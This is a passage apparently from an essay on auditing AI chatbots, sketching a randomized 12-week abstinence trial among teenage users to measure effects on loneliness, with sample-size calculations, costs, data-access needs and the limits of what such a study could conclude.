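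The company would draw a random sample of users aged 13 to 17 who chat on at least three days a week, and the assessor would invite them to take part with their parents' consent. A random half would stop using this chatbot and its main rivals for 12 weeks, with a blocker on their devices, while the others carried on as usual. The blocker would cover rivals because many teenagers would otherwise switch to one. Asking teenagers to stop is easier to justify than asking lonely teenagers to chat more. Some may rely on the chatbot, though, so clinicians would need to monitor both groups.

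The required sample size depends mostly on the smallest effect the assessor wants to detect. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pooled several experiments in which people left Facebook, and found that well-being rose by only 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people. If only 70% of those asked to stop using a service do so, the average effect shrinks to 70% of its size. Accounting for how lonely each person was at the start makes the estimate more precise, which reduces the required sample by about 36% if the first and last scores have a correlation of 0.6.

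| Teenagers needed per group | To detect an effect of 0.10 | To detect an effect of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| If 70% comply | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| After adjusting for loneliness at the start | 2,050 | 8,200 |
| Allowing for 20% dropping out | 2,560 | 10,250 |

The study would therefore need about 5,100 teenagers to detect an effect of 0.10, or 20,500 to detect one of 0.05. On the same bell curve, an effect of 0.10 would raise the share of very lonely teenagers from about 16% to 18%.

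This comparison alone would reveal more about chatbots in general than about one company's product. A third group of 2,560 could use a version of the same chatbot without a feature under suspicion, such as an affectionate tone or a memory of past chats. Only the company could build that version. The assessor would also need:

- usage records for consenting participants, including how often they really stopped
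- a log of every change to the model during the study
- Clio-style summaries of participants' conversations, with consent
- a contract that lets the assessor publish without the company's approval.

Vetted researchers in the EU might get access to some of these records under the Digital Services Act, but the Act doesn't clearly require a company to run an experiment.

Participants and staff would cost far more than computing. Paying 5,100 teenagers $100 each would come to $510,000, before recruitment, parental consent and clinicians. If each teenager had ten conversations a week for 12 weeks, summarising all 612,000 conversations would cost about $300 at Clio's 2024 price.

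Loneliness also depends on what friends do. If a whole class now spends its evenings with a chatbot instead of together, one pupil who stops may have nobody to meet. The assessor could randomise entire schools instead, but pupils at the same school tend to be similar, so each adds less information. With 100 participants per school and 2% of the variation in loneliness occurring between schools, the sample would need to be three times as large, or about 15,200 teenagers in 152 schools.

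The basic two-group study could at most support a conclusion such as "Among teenagers who used this chatbot at least three days a week and agreed to take part, giving up chatbots for 12 weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.17)." If the estimate were zero, the interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.07, so the assessor could rule out a large effect but not a small one. Participants would know which group they were in, which might influence their answers.

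The result wouldn't show that the chatbot had made any particular teenager lonely, or that stopping for 12 weeks undoes the effects of several years. It also might not apply to the next model. To turn the experiment into an audit, a regulator or another legitimate body would have to decide beforehand how much extra loneliness is unacceptable.
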